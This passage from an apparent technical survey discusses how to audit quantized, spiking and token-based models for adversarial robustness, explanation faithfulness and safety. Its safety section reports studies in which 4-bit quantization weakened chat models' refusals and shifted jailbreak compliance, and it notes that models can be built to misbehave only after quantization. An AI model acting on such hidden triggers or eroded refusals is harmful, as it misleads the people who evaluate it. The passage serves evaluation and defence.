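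BIM and the Carlini-Wagner attack used the STE for the rounded activations. At 4 bits, these gradients worked about as well as in the full-precision network. ZOO failed, although it measures the network's real outputs. Its central differences shift one pixel by a small amount, so the measured slope is 0 if no activation reaches a new level and very large if one does. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that SPSA copes better because its estimates suit noisy functions. An auditor who ran only ZOO on the 4-bit network would have reported 73 percent accuracy under attack, although BIM reduces the network's accuracy to 6 percent.

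The fully binary network shows clearer signs of masking, since SPSA beats BIM at the same budget. But rounding may not be the only reason, because BIM follows the gradient of the ordinary loss, which saturates, while SPSA and the Carlini-Wagner attack use differences between logits. The Carlini-Wagner attack could also make larger changes to individual pixels. The experiment did not separate the effects of the loss and the rounding. The lack of masking with 1-bit weights alone seems to contradict Gupta and Ajanthan, but these networks also kept their first and last layers in full precision.

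*Defensive Quantization* (Lin, Gan and Han, 2019) includes a comparison that separates rounding from another possible cause. Lin and colleagues rebuilt an earlier defence that combined 2-bit activations with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, and adversarial training. Its accuracy under white-box PGD was 71.03 percent, compared with 50.51 percent for a full-precision network trained the same way. Under a black-box attack, which should be weaker, its accuracy was only 61.57 percent, below the full-precision network's 65.58 percent.

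They then replaced tanh with a ReLU capped at 6 and kept the 2-bit rounding. White-box accuracy fell to 48.90 percent, below the black-box accuracy of 59.44 percent, so the sign of masking disappeared. Tanh was therefore the main cause. Its slope is 0.42 at an input of 1 but only 0.01 at 3, and backpropagation multiplies these slopes across layers, which shrinks the gradient.

Evidence for 8-bit networks is more reassuring. *AERIAL* (2026) tests networks that classify electrical recordings of the brain. PGD reduced the accuracy of a simulated 8-bit network to 22.57 percent, and PGD examples made on the full-precision version reduced it to 22.78 percent. In a version with quantization-aware training, the input gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the full-precision gradient. If the simulation used the STE, that similarity is weak evidence, because the STE removes the rounding from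 the backward pass. The attack results are stronger evidence because accuracy was measured with rounding in the forward pass.

### Whether robustness results carry over

In *AERIAL*'s experiment, attacks on the full-precision network were almost as effective on the 8-bit one. But Bernhard and colleagues found that at 1 to 4 bits, most of their attacks transferred poorly between precisions, and the networks' input gradients were nearly perpendicular to each other. They suggest that rounding can erase an adversarial change by mapping the original and altered values to the same quantized value.

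However, they trained a separate network for each precision. Two full-precision networks trained separately would also differ, and the paper does not report by how much. Low similarity between gradients is evidence about rounding only if it is lower than the similarity between two training runs at the same precision. Post-training quantization avoids this problem because the quantized network starts from the full-precision network's weights.

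A quantized network can keep its accuracy on ordinary images and still become easier to attack. Lin and colleagues found that rounding activations to 4 bits lowered a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images only from 94.8 to 93.9 percent, but its accuracy under a one-step attack fell from 39.3 to 19.0 percent. They explain that rounding removes small disturbances but enlarges those big enough to cross into the next level, and that disturbances grow from layer to layer. Quantization can also raise accuracy under attack. In Bernhard and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of attack left 12 percent accuracy at full precision and 18 percent at 4 bits. One-step attacks are also a weak measure of robustness, since PGD, a multi-step attack, reduced one of Lin and colleagues' ordinary full-precision networks to 1 percent accuracy at the same budget.

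### Explanations before and after quantization

An explanation of a full-precision network may not hold for its quantized version. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, tested five image networks on two small tasks, telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. After training, they rounded only the weights, to 8 bits (INT8) or 4 bits (INT4). They call the loss of accuracy marginal but give no accuracy figures for the individual networks.

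The study compared Grad-CAM and LIME explanations. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a class score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, averages it over each map, and uses those averages as weights to sum the maps into a heatmap. LIME instead uses the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. The table shows the average correlation between each quantized network's map and the full-precision network's map.

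| Network | Grad-CAM, INT8 | Grad-CAM, INT4 | LIME, INT8 | LIME, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

Rabbi and colleagues conclude that quantization can change how a network reaches its decisions even when it loses little accuracy. The Grad-CAM results support this better than the LIME results. Grad-CAM uses no random samples, and it needs no surrogate gradient here because only the weights are rounded. EfficientNet-B0's correlation of 0.670 therefore reflects a real difference between the original and quantized networks' maps.

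LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same unchanged network can give different maps. Rabbi and colleagues do not report how much repeated runs differ. DenseNet161's 0.987 shows that LIME was stable for that network, but this need not hold for EfficientNet-B0. EfficientNet-B0's INT8 and INT4 maps also correlated weakly, at 0.162, as they would if every map were mostly noise. The overlap between the most important 20 percent of pixels at full precision and at INT8 was 0.143, compared with about 0.11 for two random selections. Running LIME twice on the full-precision network with different random seeds would show how much of the difference between maps is noise. If those two maps also correlated at about 0.23, the INT8 result would be no evidence of a change.

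Rabbi and colleagues also removed the highest-ranked regions from each image, added them back in a separate test, and recorded the network's confidence. Quantization barely changed the results in most cases, and they infer that it does not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. Similar scores on this test can't show that the features stayed the same, because each map can be equally faithful to its own network even if the two networks rely on different regions.

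For images that only the quantized network misclassified, the average correlation between the two networks' Grad-CAM maps was negative, as low as −0.626. The paper interprets this as a shift to different visual evidence. But if each map was drawn for the class its own network predicted, the maps could be negatively correlated even if both networks used the same features. With two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the maps would tend to highlight opposite regions. Drawing both maps for the same class would distinguish between these explanations.

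### Salient neurons in quantized language models

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) uses integrated gradients to count the neurons that contribute most to a language model's prediction. It defines a neuron as salient if its score exceeds 80 percent of the highest score in its layer, and counts salient neurons in three layers of each model on a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

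| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

Quantization raised the count in the two smaller models and lowered it in Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B. Singh and Sajjad suggest that smaller models use more neurons to make up for lost precision. But five models are too few to establish a pattern by size, and Llama-2-7B does not fit this one.

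The counts are also weak evidence of whether quantization preserved an explanation. Llama-2-7B has almost the same number of salient neurons at 8 and 16 bits, but they could be different neurons. The threshold depends on the top score in the layer, so a rise in one neuron's score can remove others from the count even if their behavior hasn't changed. The 8-bit format also rounds activations, so its integrated gradients depend on a surrogate gradient for the rounding step.

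Quantization can also degrade explanations written by the model itself. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) prompts language models to identify the input features behind their answers. Quantization made these attributions less faithful on average, especially in smaller models, and no quantization method was consistently better than the others.

### Safety behaviour after quantization

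A developer may test a chat model's refusals at full precision and then release a 4-bit copy. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and format across six models. In nine of them, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, so a developer who checked only quality could have approved them. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample data to choose the 4-bit values.

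Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, asked whether changes in safety behaviour after quantization come from the particular rounding errors or would follow from any disturbance of the same size. The study covered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found a significant shift in two. When Kaya started the reply with eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 18.0 percent of cases at full precision and 24.2 percent at 4 bits. Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent.

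Kaya computed the rounding error E for each weight matrix W and built comparison models with other errors of the same size. Some had the real errors in shuffled order, some had normally distributed noise, and one had the real error with its sign reversed, giving weights W − E. The table gives the change from full precision in percentage points.

| Version of the model | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
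|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six random errors of the same size | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| 8-bit | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The changes also grew almost in proportion to the error as Kaya scaled it from half its real size to double, as a first-order approximation predicts. If g is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the weights, an error E changes the behaviour by about g · E. This change reverses sign when E does and averages to zero over random errors. The evidence is less clear for Llama-3.2-3B. Its three shuffled versions lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points, so the size of the errors may account for part of that model's shift.

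Neither the probability a model assigns to ordinary text nor its internal measurements would have caught these changes. Half of the real quantization error lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.8 points while hardly changing the probability it assigned to ordinary text. The 4-bit version also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer. Kaya found that the 4-bit errors moved the models along an internal direction associated with refusal, but so did errors that left behaviour unchanged. Kadadekar tried four kinds of internal measurement, and none reliably identified the dangerous combinations.

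These results concern accidental changes, but as Kaya notes, someone can also construct a model that misbehaves only once it has been quantized.

The measured size of a change depends heavily on how the researcher detects refusals. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. With a keyword detector, the average drop in refusal at 4 bits was 4.7 points. After calibration against human labels, the rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points. The original detector missed many refusals, partly because one family of models used a curly apostrophe that the keyword list did not include. Human labels can also reveal a larger effect. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya's own labels gave a rise of 19.4 points (95 percent interval 6.0 to 33.4) instead of 6.2.

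Multiple-choice scores can be even less stable. Abbas and colleagues measured how 4-bit quantization affected one model's ability to choose a correct answer over an invented one. On the same questions, quantization raised the model's score by 9.8 points under one scoring rule and lowered it by 13.6 points under another.

### Auditing the deployed version

These findings suggest the following procedure for a quantized model.

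1. Obtain the version that users run, along with its software and settings. If only a simulation is available, compare it with the real system on a sample of inputs. In *AERIAL*, simulated and native 8-bit versions of one network had accuracies of 59.22 and 58.99 percent but disagreed on 2.6 percent of predictions. A finding about a single input therefore needs a rerun on the real system. The batch can matter too. With one popular 8-bit format, Abbas and colleagues found that rearranging the questions in a batch changed 57 to 119 percent as many answers as quantization itself had.

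2. Find out whether the model rounds its weights, its activations or both. If it rounds only the weights, load the rounded weights and differentiate that network. If it also rounds activations, record the surrogate.

3. Check for saturation by counting the inputs whose loss gradient is exactly zero and looking for probabilities very close to 1. If there are many, use the difference between two logits, or rescale the logits and confirm that no prediction changes.

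4. Search for failures with a gradient attack on the logits and with an attack that only queries the model, using steps large enough to cross rounding levels. Inputs that broke the full-precision model are also worth trying, because each takes only one run. If they no longer work, that alone is not evidence of robustness.

5. Explain the same output of both models with the same method and settings. For a method that uses random samples, repeat it on one unchanged model first to measure its own variation. Then change the highest-ranked features and rerun the quantized model.

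6. Test safety behaviour by giving the original and the quantized model the same prompts, including harmless ones that resemble attacks. Report the change in the overall rate, with an 8-bit version for comparison. In Kaya's first test, 8-bit rounding changed the label on 3 to 10 percent of prompts without a significant change in the rate, so a few changed answers prove little. People should label a sample of the replies, including some on which the automatic judge found no change.

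Auditors have to repeat the audit when the developer changes the quantization format, even if the number of bits stays the same. Kaya tested two versions of Qwen2.5-3B that both used 5 bits per weight, counting the scaling factors. One produced 4.1 points more harmful continuations than the original, and the other showed no significant change.

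## Auditing spiking neural networks

A spiking neuron adds up its input over a series of time steps and sends out a pulse, called a spike, when the total reaches a threshold. Researchers call the running total the membrane potential, after the voltage across the wall of a nerve cell. In the common "leaky" version, the neuron keeps a fraction λ of its old potential at each step and adds the new input I. With V for the potential, s for the output and θ for the threshold, this is

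V(t) = λ · V(t − 1) · (1 − s(t − 1)) + I(t)

s(t) = 1 if V(t) ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

The factor 1 − s(t − 1) is the reset, which wipes out the old potential after a spike.

Suppose λ is 0.5, θ is 1 and the input is 0.6 at every step. The potential is 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05, so the neuron spikes at the third step and resets, and the potential is 0.6 again at the fourth. Over these four steps, the neuron spikes once. It would not spike with an input below 0.533, but it would spike twice with an input from 0.667 to just under 1, and four times with an input of 1 or more. The spike count is a step function of the input, so its derivative is 0 except at the jumps.

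Spiking neural networks interest developers because chips designed for spikes save energy by doing little work when no spike arrives. Direct coding, a common way to input an image, feeds the network the same pixel values at every step. Poisson coding instead draws a random image of zeros and ones at each step, with brighter pixels more likely to be 1.

Spiking networks are the clearest example of models that need surrogates for both training and auditing. In a standard spiking network, every route from input to output passes through spikes, so the exact gradient is 0 wherever it exists. By contrast, a quantized network that rounds only its weights still has a useful exact gradient. Each spiking neuron's potential also carries over from one time step to the next, so backpropagation must go through time as well as layers, which gives errors in the surrogate more chances to build up.

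The auditor's surrogate doesn't have to match the developer's. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* that running a finished network requires only its structure and weights, so an outsider may not know which surrogate the developer used to train it.

### How the choice of surrogate changes measured robustness

Lun and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier with several surrogate gradients and attacked each trained network using several surrogates. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of the one-step fast gradient sign method with a budget of 8/255. Each column is one trained network.

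| Surrogate used in the attack | Trained with rectangle, width 1 | Trained with rectangle, width 0.5 | Trained with triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, width 0.5 | 27.2 | 29.3 | 26.3 |
| Triangle | 41.3 | 38.4 | 36.3 |
| Rectangle, width 1 | 52.4 | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| Rectangle, width 2 | 64.1 | 50.7 | 55.7 |
| Arctangent | 68.6 | 65.4 | 68.1 |
| Potential-dependent | 79.6 | 79.9 | 79.8 |

The numbers vary much more down the columns than across the rows, so the attacker's surrogate mattered more here than the developer's. Attacking with the training surrogate was never the strongest choice for these three networks, though for two others it was the strongest of the fixed shapes. The last row shows Lun and colleagues' method, a bell curve whose width matches the spread of the network's membrane potentials.

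A longer attack can hide the differences between surrogates or leave them in place. On an undefended network, PGD at the same budget succeeded at least 92 percent of the time with every surrogate tested. On an adversarially trained network, it succeeded 28 percent of the time with the training surrogate and 62 percent with the potential-dependent one. An auditor who used only the training surrogate would have missed more than half of the failures found with the potential-dependent surrogate.

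One remedy is to attack with many surrogates and count an image as safe only if every attack fails. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (Schmolli, Baronig and colleagues, 2025) did this with 19 surrogates. Sixteen were triangles, rectangles and exponential curves of different widths and heights, and the others included the STE. The network tested had 90 percent of its connections removed and correctly classified 89.5 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy fell to 54.8 percent under a one-step attack with the training surrogate and to 41.1 percent under the ensemble.

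The best single surrogate left accuracy at 50.4 percent, so about nine points of the drop came from images that the network misclassified only under other rules. The STE left accuracy at 88.8 percent, almost what it was without an attack. It gives every neuron a slope of 1, including neurons so far from the threshold that no permitted change could make them spike.

Schmolli and colleagues also ran Square Attack, which queries the model without using gradients. With 5,000 queries, it reduced accuracy to 36.3 percent. That is well below the accuracy after the one-step attack with the training surrogate, but above the 26.1 percent after ten steps of PGD with the ensemble. This is the order to expect if the ensemble's gradients are informative.

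### Adapting the surrogate to each neuron

An ensemble still applies the same curve to every neuron at once. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the curve's steepness for each neuron, based on how far that neuron usually is from its threshold.

They start with a measure of how much of the gradient a surrogate loses. Let u be the distance between a neuron's potential and its threshold, and let g be a surrogate whose curve has an area of 1. The degree of gradient vanishing is

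G(u) = ∫ g(t) dt, from −u to u

G is the share of the area under the surrogate derivative that lies closer to the threshold than the neuron's membrane potential does. It is 0 at the threshold and approaches 1 far away, where the surrogate derivative is close to 0. For the sigmoid surrogate with steepness β = 10, G is 0.24 at a distance of 0.05 and 0.99 at a distance of 0.5. For the true derivative, G is 1 at every distance except 0.

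A steeper surrogate is closer to the real step but loses more of the gradient. Wang and colleagues set a limit A on the average loss and make the surrogate as steep as that limit allows. Because the surrogate never rises as u grows, G is a concave function of the distance, so its average is at most its value at the average distance. It is therefore enough to choose

β = c / (average distance from the threshold)

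where c depends on A and the shape of the surrogate. For a sigmoid with A = 0.87, c is about 2.67. A neuron that is 0.5 from its threshold on average gets a β of 5.3, and one that is 0.1 away gets 26.7. The attack keeps a running average of the distance for every neuron, time step and image, and updates β as it alters the image. It also lowers β somewhat for neurons whose distance fluctuates.

Wang and colleagues also changed PGD. Their version divides a running sum of past gradients by the square root of a running sum of the squared gradients, so a pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign moves less. It then caps each pixel's move at the step size.

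The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 attack steps with a budget of 8/255. The networks differ only in their type of adversarial training.

| Training | No attack | Training surrogate, AutoPGD | Adaptive surrogate, AutoPGD | Adaptive surrogate, modified PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 78.7 | 24.6 | 15.9 | 11.6 |
| With weight regularization | 80.0 | 29.2 | 18.5 | 13.6 |
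| With a penalty that makes gradients sparse | 77.9 | 39.2 | 26.2 | 23.0 |
| TRADES | 81.1 | 33.7 | 24.1 | 20.4 |

(The paper gives attack success rates, and the table subtracts them from 100. This assumes that the rates cover all test images. On another dataset in the paper they are all multiples of 0.1 percent, which fits a full test set of 1,000 images. If they cover only images that the network first classified correctly, the accuracies under attack are even lower.)

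The surrogate mattered more than the change to PGD. With the training surrogate, modified PGD had almost no effect, leaving the first network with 24.9 percent accuracy instead of 24.6. Adapting the surrogate's steepness also made its shape less important. Across five shapes, the attacks left that network with 16.0 to 22.1 percent accuracy with a carefully tuned fixed steepness and 10.5 to 13.2 percent with an adaptive one.

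The most extreme result came from parallel spiking neurons, which have no reset and learn a separate threshold for each time step. A network of these neurons kept 55.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under HART, an attack derived for a different neuron model, but only 21.5 percent when the attack used the training surrogate and 1.4 percent under the adaptive method. An auditor who used only HART would have wrongly reported that the network was fairly robust.

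Attacks that run for too few steps can also make a network look more robust than it is. Wang and colleagues found the potential-dependent surrogate weaker than the training surrogate over 100 steps, contrary to earlier results. They suggest that the earlier comparisons, which used ten steps of PGD, may only have shown which method raises the loss fastest at the start. In the supplement to *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, the loss under the adaptive attack levels off only at around 1,000 steps. The adaptive attack is only modestly slower per step, taking 15.4 seconds for 100 steps on 256 images, compared with 11.3 seconds for the training surrogate.

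Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. The successful attacks are strong evidence for this, but weaker evidence for the paper's claim that the adaptive gradients are accurate. The adaptive gradient would be especially hard to interpret as an attribution, because each neuron's steepness corresponds to a different size of change and depends on the images the attack has already tried. The method is also not always the strongest, since HART did slightly better with Poisson coding.

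### Robustness attributed to sparse gradients

*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (Luu and Luu, 2026) found that some spiking networks with no defence seemed more robust than defended ones. Under a seven-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, an undefended SEW-ResNet50 kept 40.6 percent accuracy, while the best published figure the paper cites for a defended network is 22.7 percent. The undefended network was much less accurate on unaltered images, at 73.3 percent compared with 92.7 percent for the defended one.

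Luu and Luu's explanation is that many entries of the network's gradients are exactly 0. One cause is max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window, so the other values get no gradient. About 38 percent of the gradient entries at the pooling layer were 0. They cite a theoretical result that a network with fewer nonzero entries in its input gradient is less vulnerable to adversarial changes, relative to its vulnerability to random ones.

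To test this explanation, they checked the length of the gradients at each layer and found it stable, which they take as evidence against gradient masking. They then replaced max pooling with average pooling, which gives every value in the window a share of the gradient. In the smaller SEW-ResNet18, accuracy under PGD fell from 34.3 to 25.7 percent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73.8 to 75.8 percent.

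Neither test distinguishes robustness from gradient masking. A gradient can have constant length and still point the wrong way, as with round(x) − 0.1x. The pooling experiment changed both the network and its gradient, so either change could explain the drop. A better test would keep max pooling in the forward pass and use the gradient of average pooling only in the backward pass. A drop in accuracy would then show that the zero gradients had been hiding failures.

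The theoretical argument has a similar gap. It assumes that the gradient describes how the network responds, but a spiking network's gradient comes from a surrogate, so a pixel with a gradient of 0 can still affect the output.

The input coding may add to the problem. Luu and Luu used phase coding, which represents a pixel value as a series of spikes with weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. This step is discrete, much like thermometer encoding, and their analysis of the network's layers does not cover it.

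They acknowledge that obfuscated gradients may have influenced their results, and they report no black-box attack. They also call for new attacks on networks whose gradients are too sparse for ordinary white-box attacks to work, a condition close to gradient masking. Sparse gradients may still accompany some real robustness. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the network trained to have sparse gradients stayed 11 points ahead of standard adversarial training under the strongest attack. However, that network was also adversarially trained, so the result is not evidence that undefended networks are robust.

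### An unusual failure in an object detector

*Fluently Lying* tests an attack designed to lower the total of an object detector's confidence scores, which normally makes detections disappear. An ordinary detector, YOLOv3-tiny, lost 99.6 percent of its detections. The spiking detector, EMS-YOLO, lost only 29 percent, but nearly all the remaining ones were wrong. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the boxes and labels match the real objects, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. A safety monitor that only counted detections could easily miss such a failure.

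Besides the weakness of transfer attacks, the paper offers two arguments that masking does not explain this behaviour. First, modifying the attack to also try to disturb the membrane potentials increased the loss of precision on EMS-YOLO from 92.0 to 94.4 percent but made almost no difference on three other spiking detectors. Second, attacks with more steps removed more detections, as they should if the gradients are informative.

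The result of the modified attack is weak evidence, because ordinary PGD had already removed at least 91 percent of the other detectors' precision. The effect of extra steps supports the claim that the gradients carry information, but it also suggests that ten steps were too few, as do the paper's numbers for EMS-YOLO.

| Attack | Budget | Detections removed | Precision lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% |
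| PGD, 10 steps | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% |
| AutoPGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

The share of detections removed fell from 75 to 29 percent as the budget grew, which is a standard symptom of masking. The attack minimises a quantity closely related to the number of detections, but not the number itself. AutoPGD, a better attack, removed 89 percent at the largest budget, which eliminated most of the unusual pattern.

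The altered images do make the detector report objects that are not there. *Fluently Lying* attributes this failure to the kind of arithmetic the network uses, but that explanation is doubtful because only one of the four spiking detectors showed the pattern, and the black-box tests were limited to transfer attacks. A query-based attack aimed directly at producing wrong detections could test whether the other detectors can fail in the same way.

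### Explaining the output of a spiking network

Some attribution methods for spiking networks do not use surrogate gradients. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) introduces Temporal Spike Attribution (TSA), which computes its scores from a forward pass, using only the spike times, the weights, and the potentials of the output neurons. The experiments used surrogate gradients only to train the networks.

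TSA first scores each neuron by its recent spikes, with older ones counting for less. Suppose a spike loses half its value with every step, and a neuron in a layer of four spiked two steps ago but not since. That spike is worth 0.25, which one version of TSA uses as the neuron's score. The other version also subtracts, for each silent step, the value a spike would have had then, divided by the number of neurons in the layer. Here it subtracts (1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.375, for a score of −0.125. TSA then multiplies these scores by the weights, layer by layer, and finally by the probability of each class.

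TSA's scores avoid surrogates but may still be unfaithful, because TSA ignores how close a hidden neuron came to its threshold, which is the information a surrogate tries to supply. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested the scores on a synthetic task with two on-off signals and on household sensor recordings from which the network had to recognise activities such as sleeping or eating breakfast. They inverted the highest-scoring stretches of input one after another, turning spikes into silence and silence into spikes, and measured the area under the resulting performance curve. A small area means that the method found stretches that mattered to the network's performance.

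On the household data, the version of TSA that counts silence scored 0.006 for a one-layer network and 0.154 for a three-layer network. Spike Activation Map (SAM), an earlier method based only on spike times, scored 0.329 and 0.377. The version of TSA that counts only spikes was not clearly better than SAM.

This evidence is useful but limited. The version that counts silence can also choose silent stretches, and inverting one inserts up to ten seconds of continuous spikes. That may disturb the network more than deleting a few spikes would, even if the stretch was unimportant. The comparison also lacks a random ranking as a baseline.

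Two of the other tests are weaker evidence than they seem. In one, Nguyen and colleagues shuffled all the input with a score of 0 and found that the predictions hardly changed. But a method that also scores the absence of spikes gives little of the input a score of 0, so little is shuffled. In the other, they measured how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. TSA's scores shrink towards 0 in deeper networks, so they would look stable on this measure even if they were wrong.

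Applied work often uses the surrogate gradient directly as an explanation. In *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nasif, Jahin and Mridha (2025) trained a spiking network to detect fraudulent bank account applications from 30 features. To explain a decision, they interpreted the absolute value of the loss gradient with respect to each feature as that feature's influence.

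The surrogate affects these scores in a way an applicant or regulator could not see. An automatic search chose each network's settings, including a "spike slope", which appears to be the steepness of the surrogate. This slope ranged from 12 to 48, so gradients from networks with different slopes would measure the effects of changes of different sizes. The output is also a concern, because the network predicts the class with the most spikes over all time steps, but the published algorithm computes the loss from the last step only. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so the score can't show whether a feature made the application look more or less suspicious.

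Nasif and colleagues support the saliency scores by noting that they agree with spike counts. Both measures come from inside the same network, and their agreement does not show how the decision would change if a feature changed. Testing this directly would mean replacing each of the 30 features once, which takes 31 runs. The network processes 100,000 applications in about 13 minutes, so the test would take only about a quarter of a second per application.

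Finite-change tests are even simpler for event cameras, which record changes in brightness as on-off events. If each pixel in a frame is 0 or 1, only one change is possible, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a step size. The difficulty is the number of pixels, about 330,000 in one dataset that Lun and colleagues used. Their attack on such data uses the surrogate gradient to pick a small set of promising pixels, flips each one separately, measures the change in loss, and keeps only the flips that help. Adding this check raised the success rate from 72 to 75 percent and reduced the median number of altered pixels from 450 to about 390. An auditor could check an attribution in the same way, using the gradient to choose which pixels to test and the measured changes to score them. The auditor could also test some random pixels to look for important ones that the gradient fails to identify.

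## Auditing language models with discrete tokens and expert routing

Tokens are discrete, so a language model's gradients can be computed only back to its token embeddings, and the points between those embeddings don't correspond to any text. Many current models have a second discrete step, in which layers route each token to a few sub-networks called experts.

### Movements that no text can make

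The smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and represents each one by 768 numbers. The gradient at a token describes how the model's output changes when those numbers shift slightly, but a user can change them only by switching to one of the 50,256 other tokens.

In *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) name the discreteness of tokens as the first obstacle to using gradient methods on text. Their basic score for a token is the squared length of the gradient at the token's embedding. This is the square of the steepest slope from that point, but there may be no other token in that direction.

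Continuous changes are also much more powerful than token swaps. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) tests forcing a model to produce a chosen continuation, either by changing its activations freely or by replacing tokens at the start of the text, trying the whole vocabulary at each position. Replacing one token controlled much less than one output token, unlike changing the activations. An audit that lets embeddings move freely can therefore find failures that no text would trigger.

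### Estimating the effect of a token swap

Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ that of a replacement, and g the gradient of the output F at e. If F is smooth along the line between them, Taylor's theorem gives

F(e′) − F(e) = g · (e′ − e) + ½ (e′ − e)ᵀ H (e′ − e)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point on that line. Dropping the second term leaves the first-order estimate, g · (e′ − e). *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses this estimate and credits it to HotFlip, a 2018 method for attacking text models.

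The estimate takes little compute because looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying the embedding table by a one-hot vector. One backward pass gives g at every position, and multiplying g by the table gives an estimate for every possible swap. For a 100-token GPT-2 prompt, that is about 5 million swaps.

The gradient-times-input score, g · e, estimates how much the output would fall if a vector of zeros replaced the token's embedding e. The zero vector is usually not the embedding of any token.

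The second term can reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the current token is at (0, 0), and the output is

F(a, b) = 2a − a² − b + b²

The gradient at (0, 0) is (2, −1).

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | (3, 0) | +6 | −3 |
| Token B | (2, 2) | +2 | +2 |
| Token C | (0.5, 0) | +1 | +0.75 |
| Token D | (0, 3) | −3 | +6 |

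The estimates rank the token with the worst effect first and the token with the best effect last. On the way to A, the output rises until a = 1, returns to its starting value at a = 2, and is 3 below it at a = 3. The gradient correctly describes the initial rise, but no token lies that close to the starting point. In general, if the slope towards a token is initially s and falls by c per unit of distance, the estimate has the wrong sign when the token is more than 2s/c away. For A, this threshold is 2.

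*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* proves in a lemma that the second term is exactly the error of a score that uses only the gradient. If each eigenvalue of H (the curvature along one of its principal directions) is at least μ in absolute value, the lemma is also supposed to guarantee that this error is at least ½μ times the squared distance between the embeddings.

This minimum holds only if the eigenvalues all have the same sign. In the example they are −2 and 2, so the lemma gives a minimum error of 8 for token B, but the actual error is 0 because the two curvatures cancel. According to a remark after the lemma, errors can be small in such directions, but the lemma does not exclude those directions.

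### Estimated and actual effects in a real model

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, searched for short texts that strongly activate particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They compared the estimated effects of token swaps with the actual effects. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard method for this kind of search, shortlists swaps by their first-order estimates, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best.

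For each of 50 features, they took two saved searches, generated 64 new swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates, and recorded which swaps increased the activation. Tokens were about equally likely to help across all 1,024 ranks, but the largest improvements were concentrated at the top.

Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the shortlist came from the best 0.4 percent. An even spread of improvements within the shortlist means the estimate ranks good candidates poorly, but it could still separate them from the rest of the vocabulary. A second test supports this. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from the better-ranked ones.

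The estimate also systematically missed some useful tokens. Among swaps that the model gave a high probability in context, many that increased the activation had very poor estimates. The tokens at the bottom of the ranking were mostly punctuation and formatting. The results are charts without a rate of wrong signs, so they don't show how often a real swap behaves like token A.

The gradient gave the search only a modest advantage. GCG reached a higher activation than a beam search without gradients on 56.4 percent of 486 features. It did better in the model's early layers and worse in the last ones. ADAPT, which combines the two approaches, beat GCG on 70.4 percent.

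### Integrated gradients between words

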